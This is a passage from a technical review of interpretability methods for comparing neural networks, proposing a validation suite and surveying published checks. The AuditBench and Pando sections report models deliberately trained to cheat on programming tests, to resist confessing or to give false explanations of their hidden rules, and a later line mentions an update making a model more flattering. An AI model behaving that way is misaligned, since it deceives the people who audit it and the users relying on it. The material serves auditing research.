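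SAEs gave little benefit overall in AuditBench. They did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the agent's success from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16, but two text-based tools reached 15 in 16 on the same model. With another model, which cheats on programming tests, the SAE provided a relevant clue by showing latents for the format of programming problems. The agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. A low success rate can therefore mean that the agent failed to use good evidence.

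None of the AuditBench tools compares a model with its original version, so the result for SAEs is more relevant to reading one model's concepts than to comparing two models.

### Differences that prompts do not elicit

The main argument for internal methods is that they may reveal a difference before anyone has found a prompt that brings it out. Jiralerspong and Bricken defend crosscoders for this reason, as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns" that other methods must then confirm. The Gemma pair shows how a sample of prompts could miss a difference. The fine-tuned model assumed a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out such an assumption. Even on those, both models made it in less than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them.

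This pair would make a good first experiment. Researchers could run a crosscoder on the same 1,000 prompts and check whether it finds a concept related to the user's gender. If it did, that would show that the activations contain something the answers do not reveal. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because a crosscoder also cannot detect a concept that never becomes active on these prompts. Internal methods may work with less revealing prompts than text-based methods need, but the prompts must still activate the difference.

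A larger experiment has to control what an agent can learn by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pando* for methods that examine a single model. They trained 720 small models to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car with certain properties. Some learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and others learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool for examining the model's internals, and had to predict further decisions.

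When the models explained themselves correctly, an agent that read the explanations predicted 81.8% of decisions, more than it did with any internal tool. When the models gave no explanation, the agent predicted 75.0% with the ten decisions alone, 74.9% with an SAE and 79.7% with a gradient-based method that estimates how much each property influences the decision. The SAE also made no difference when the explanations were false. Access to the models' internals was therefore useful, but not through the SAE's concepts. The SAEs came from a public collection and were not trained on the fine-tuned models, so they may have lacked latents for the new rules.

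The same design could test model comparison. Each pair would contain a planted difference that appears only under a rare condition, and the researchers would confirm that it appears there and is absent from answers to ordinary prompts. Agents with the same number of prompts would then receive one of these:

- no tool
- a language model's summary of differences between the answers
- averaged activation differences
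- the concepts reported by a crosscoder or another concept-based method
- a concept report from an unrelated pair of models

The last condition is a placebo that tests whether agents do better or worse merely because they have more material to follow up. The results would support concept extraction if its agents found more of the planted differences than agents in every other condition, without raising more false alarms on pairs that differ only in their random seed.

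The planted differences should also come from several kinds of training. In AuditBench, internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 47% on one group of models but lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours vary with the training method and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

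Such an experiment would need many models. If one tool finds 50% of the differences and another finds 70%, testing them on separate sets of model pairs would take about 90 pairs per tool for an 80% chance of a significant result. Testing every tool on the same pairs would usually reduce that number.

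## A validation suite and what published methods have passed

Each check guards against a different error, so the checks a comparison needs depend on the claim it is meant to support. The last column gives the weaker claim that usually still holds when a stronger one fails.

| Claim | Checks it needs | What remains if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both models have learned this concept | Permutation null, random networks, random dictionaries | Both models respond to the same inputs |
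| Only this model has this concept | Second seed, search of the other model's activations and reconstruction error, pairs with no planted difference | One dictionary contains a latent that the other lacks |
| The models are this similar | Floor from shuffles and random networks, ceiling from retrained copies | A raw score for this method and dataset |
| The models do not differ in anything important | Planted differences of several sizes | The method found no difference |
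| This difference explains their behaviour | Replacement or removal of the concept, with random controls of equal size | The models differ in this concept |
| This name describes the concept | Second dataset, blind test with known answers | A concept with example inputs and no name |

The right null baseline for a claim that two models differ is a pair of models without a difference, such as two copies trained from different seeds. Shuffling the inputs does not work for this because it destroys the agreement between the models, so almost every concept looks exclusive to one of them.

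### The order of the checks

Running the cheap checks first shortens the list of candidates before the expensive ones begin:

1. Compare a dictionary with itself, to catch mistakes such as misaligned inputs.
2. Shuffle the inputs and repeat the search for matches.
3. Look for each apparently exclusive concept in the other model's activations and reconstruction error.
4. Repeat the comparison on a second dataset and score the names there.
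5. Replace or remove concepts, and make changes of equal size in other directions.
6. Extract new dictionaries from the same models with different seeds.
7. Train dictionaries with frozen random parts.
8. Extract dictionaries from untrained networks.
9. Retrain the models themselves, with and without planted differences.

Steps 1 to 5 use existing dictionaries, steps 6 to 8 need a new dictionary for every run, and step 9 needs new models as well. Step 5 can wait until the list is short, because it supports a separate claim.

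An early check can bias a later one if both use the same inputs. A pair of latents that passed the shuffles partly by luck has an inflated match score, which makes it more likely to outscore the matches from untrained networks. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the candidates on one half of the inputs and running the later tests on the other half.

### What to fix in advance

An analyst who tries several layers, filters and cut-offs and keeps the best result can make a weak match look strong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which research groups reached different results from the same brain-imaging data and the same question. Before running the comparison, researchers should therefore write down:

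- the layers and the dataset, including how they will split it
- the type and size of the dictionary, and the number of seeds
- the match score, its cut-off and every filter
- the number of null runs
- the result that would make them withdraw the claim

Choices made by hand matter too. When Kondapaneni and colleagues used RSVC to compare a network trained on birds with one trained on birds and cars, they kept the quarter of concepts whose replacement changed the output most, looked at the 15 of those with the largest loss of similarity, and picked the easiest to interpret as examples. They describe this openly, and it is a sensible way to find illustrations, but the resulting examples cannot show how often such concepts are interpretable.

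Some settings have to be tuned. Researchers can do this on object classes or texts that they leave out of the final comparison.

### How many null runs

A single test needs at least 19 null runs to reach a p-value of 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. The test is valid with any number of runs, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, but a small number makes it easy to miss a real effect. Suppose a null run has a 2% chance of equalling or beating the observed score. With 19 runs, the score must beat all of them to reach 0.05, which has a 68% probability. With 99 runs, up to four may equal or beat it, and the probability of passing rises to about 95%.

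Testing many concepts takes more runs. If the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is to accept r out of m concepts at a tolerated share q of false matches, the smallest sufficient number of null runs is

B = m/(q · r) − 1

For 1,000 concepts and q = 0.05, that is 199 runs if 100 of the concepts have the lowest possible p-value, and 1,999 if only 10 do.

Shuffles take little enough compute for this, but untrained networks usually take too much. With 19 untrained networks, an analyst can instead require that a concept's match between the trained models beats its best match across all 19. A concept that needs no training has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing by luck, so the analyst can estimate the number of lucky passes and report it with the result.

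### What to report when checks disagree

An average over all the checks would hide the most useful information, which is where a concept fails. Different patterns of results justify different statements:

- **The match beats the shuffles but not the untrained networks.** Both models respond to the same inputs, and these data do not show that either had to learn to.
- **The match disappears with a new SAE seed.** Two particular dictionaries share the concept, and the result says little about the models.
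- **A concept looks exclusive, but the other model's reconstruction error predicts it.** The extraction missed the concept, so the authors should withdraw the claim.
- **A concept passes every test for exclusivity, but retrained copies have just as many such concepts.** The difference between these two models may be real, but there is no evidence that the new architecture or training data caused it.
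- **Swapping a concept changes the output no more than a control of equal size.** The models may differ in the concept, but it does not explain their behaviour.
- **The concept never becomes active on the second dataset.** The authors should list it as untested and not count it as a pass or a failure.

### A worked run with invented numbers

Suppose researchers compare a middle layer of two language models that share a tokenizer. They train an SAE on each model and find 1,000 candidate pairs of latents. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

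| Check | Rule for passing | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation null | Significant after 1,999 shuffles of whole documents and a Benjamini-Hochberg correction | 60 | 940 |
| Second dataset | Correlation of at least 0.5 on new text | 160 | 780 |
| Seeds | Both latents reappear in two further SAEs on their own model | 260 | 520 |
| Random dictionary | Better match than in an SAE with a frozen random encoder | 50 | 470 |
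| Random networks | Better match than in all 19 untrained copies of the second model | 290 | 180 |
| Effect on output | Removing each latent changes the two models' predictions in similar ways, unlike changes of equal size in other directions | 120 | 60 |

As expected, the shuffles remove few pairs. Of the 160 pairs that the second dataset removes, 70 match poorly on the new text and 90 never activate and so are untested. The 260 pairs that fail the seed check may still represent real concepts that this type of SAE does not find reliably.

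The comparison with untrained networks removes the most pairs, 290, mainly pairs of latents that respond to a single word. If the test catches 95% of unlearned matches, there were about 305 in total, and about 15 of the 180 remaining pairs are unlearned matches that passed by chance.

The results support the claim that 180 of 1,000 candidate pairs passed the tests for shared learned concepts, about 15 of them probably by luck, and that 60 of the 180 also had similar effects on the two models' predictions. This does not mean that the models share 18% of their concepts, because the candidates were never a full list of either model's concepts, and 350 of them dropped out because they were untested or hard to reproduce. For the same reasons, the other 820 pairs are not evidence that the models differ.

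### Two published protocols

Researchers have published at least two general procedures that overlap with this suite, but neither is designed for comparing models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ends with a four-step protocol for anyone who proposes a new type of SAE:

1. Train the three frozen baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings. The frozen decoder starts from vectors with the same correlations as real activations, and the other two baselines start from vectors drawn evenly from all directions.
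2. Score the SAE and all three baselines on every metric that supports the claim of meaningful features.
3. Use several seeds where feasible.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately, without a single verdict of pass or fail.

The protocol is easy to follow, and its first step initializes the frozen decoder in the stronger of the two possible ways. But it sets no minimum gap between the SAE and the baselines, and an SAE could beat all three baselines and still produce a different dictionary with every seed. To compare two models, researchers would have to add a step that counts how many matches each baseline produces with the other model's dictionary.

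The frozen-decoder baseline would have to be changed for crosscoders, because if a latent's two decoder vectors are frozen at the same length, its relative norm is always 0.5 and it can never count as exclusive. Researchers could freeze only the vectors' directions and let training change their lengths. The baseline would then show how many exclusive latents appear when the directions are random.

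The workflow in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is broader and applies to any interpretability method. Authors first specify three things: the questions that an explanation should answer about a network, the kinds of explanation they allow, and a measure of error. The quality of an explanation e is its average error over the questions,

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, answer according to e)

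where q is a question and D is the error measure. The authors then report how large this error remains for their chosen explanation, whether other explanations fit equally well, and how much the result varies between seeds, datasets and analysis choices. They test the claim against null baselines such as untrained networks. Finally, they state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

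Checking for other explanations that fit equally well is the most valuable addition for model comparison. The paper's example is a tiny network that copies an input X, either 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B. The output is 1 if at least one of the units is 1. If an analyst switches off either unit, the other still produces the right output. "A", "B" and "A and B together" therefore explain the network's ordinary behaviour equally well. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help to choose between A and B, because they are equally simple.

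The analyst can settle it with a further intervention, setting A to 1 while X is 0. The output becomes 1, which "B" alone cannot explain. The same test on B rules out "A" alone, so only "A and B together" remains.

The paper applies this example to a single network, but a comparison can go wrong in the same way. Given two identical copies of the network, a method might return "A" for one and "B" for the other, and an analyst would report a difference that does not exist. To claim a difference, researchers would have to show that no explanation fits both models well.

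Some null baselines that the workflow recommends do not suit every comparison. One is a random rotation of the activations, which takes almost no computation. A rotation leaves all distances between inputs unchanged, so RDX would return the same image grids, and linear centred kernel alignment and canonical correlation would not change either. Researchers should therefore first check that a null baseline removes the structure that their match score measures.

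### Which checks five methods have run

The table covers RSVC and RDX, both from Kondapaneni and colleagues, the universal SAEs of Thasarathan and colleagues, the paired SAE latents of Lan and colleagues, and crosscoders. The evidence on crosscoders comes from several papers that use different versions of the method, so a pass for one version does not count as a pass for the others.

| Check | RSVC | RDX | Universal SAEs | Paired SAE latents | Crosscoders |
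|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation null | Not reported | Unsuitable for differences | Not reported | Passed overall, but one of six word groups failed; search not repeated | None known |
| Random networks | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | One network, inconclusive | None known |
| Random dictionary | Not reported | Has no dictionary | Passed against an easy baseline | Not reported | None known |
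| Different seeds | Passed on bird classifiers | Not reported | Not reported | Mixed, with scores of 0.38 and 0.73 | Two political latents reappeared in five and four of five runs |
| Search of the other model's activations | Part of the method | Linear alignment, which removed one difference | Not reported | No exclusive concepts claimed | L1 failed, BatchTopK mostly passed |
| Pairs with no planted difference | Seed pairs only, no false-alarm rate | Not reported | Not reported | No exclusive concepts claimed | One pair of identical copies passed |
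| Planted differences | Found 1 of 1 | Found in all 7 with printed grids; 3 more have only a score | Not reported | Not reported | Delta-Crosscoder found 10 of 10; ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow changes |
| Effect on output | Run without a control of equal size | Classifier accuracy only | Not reported | No effect claimed | BatchTopK passed, L1 failed |

None of the five methods has been tested with every check that its main claim needs. Lan and colleagues come closest for shared concepts, but they compared an untrained network only with a trained one, and their SAEs for that test were poorly reproducible. Crosscoders have the best evidence on concepts falsely identified as exclusive to one network, largely because Minder and colleagues looked for such errors.

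RSVC's concept extraction may work better for one network than for the other. Kondapaneni and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 191 for DINO and 656.5 for MAE, and they acknowledge that such differences may explain some of the similarity scores. The errors are not divided by the variance of the activations, so they do not show which network's concepts are more complete.

When Kondapaneni and colleagues compared large models with RDX, they added a check. Before looking for differences, they learned a linear transformation that makes one model's activations as similar as possible to the other's. In a comparison of the image model CLIP with a version fine-tuned on nature photographs, one group of maples in autumn colours looked specific to the original CLIP until they applied the transformation. Both models could represent the group, but the fine-tuned one gave it less weight.

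They also trained a classifier on each model's activations to see which RDX differences mattered for telling maple species apart. On a grid of mostly silver maples, the fine-tuned model's classifier got eight of nine images right, and the original model's classifier got four. They treat this as a hypothesis, which is appropriate because an exact test on nine paired images cannot give a p-value below 0.125 for these results.

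Thasarathan and colleagues applied their universal SAE, trained on everyday images, to a collection of textures and one of celebrity faces, but did not vary the seed. Reconstruction got worse, most of all for the ViT classifier, where explained variance fell from 0.59 to 0.46 on textures and 0.45 on faces. The latents that fired together most often were still the most important for reconstruction.

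Exclusivity changed more, with few latents firing in only one of the three models on the everyday images, but a separate group of such latents on the textures. The SAE and the models were the same, so the number of apparently exclusive concepts depended on the images. This is a strong reason to require a second dataset for claims about exclusive concepts, including the perspective-line latents that seemed specific to DINOv2.

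### When the full suite costs too much

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that null baselines are practical even for large models, because many need at most one pass through the network, stored activations can be reused, and few null runs are needed. This is true for probes and shuffles, but too optimistic for untrained networks when the method has to train a dictionary on each one.

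Published training times vary between methods. An SAE for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU. The invented comparison above needs 24 additional SAEs: four for the seeds, one with a frozen encoder and 19 for the untrained networks. At that rate, they would take about 12 days on one GPU. A universal SAE took about three days to train, so 19 more would take about 57 days.

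Shuffles take much less compute. For RSVC, repeating the regression and its evaluation on all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes a little over three hours on a consumer graphics card, so 19 shuffles would take about 60 hours. On 50 randomly chosen classes, they would take about three hours, so there is little reason to omit this check.

For large models, a reasonable minimum depends on the claim:

- For shared concepts, run the shuffles, a second dataset and one untrained network. A single untrained network cannot give a p-value below 0.5, but it can reveal that most of the matches arise without training.
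- For exclusive concepts, search the other model's activations and reconstruction error, and train a second dictionary on each model.
- For effects on behaviour, keep the controls of equal size, because they need no training.

Researchers can then run the rest of the suite on smaller models from the same family. A method that passes on a small model may still fail on a large one. For example, Heap and colleagues' interpretability scores separated trained from random networks in the smallest Pythia models but not in the largest. A failure on the small model is more informative, because it shows that the procedure can produce false results and gives researchers a specific error to test for in the large one.

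Exploratory work can skip more of the checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts studies that aim to generate hypotheses, which fits the use of crosscoders for screening. Authors of such studies should publish their list as candidates and leave out counts of shared or exclusive concepts. They can then run the relevant checks on the few candidates that someone wants to act on. For instance, if a latent suggests that an update made the model more flattering, a reviewer can test that latent and the model's answers without validating the thousands of other latents.
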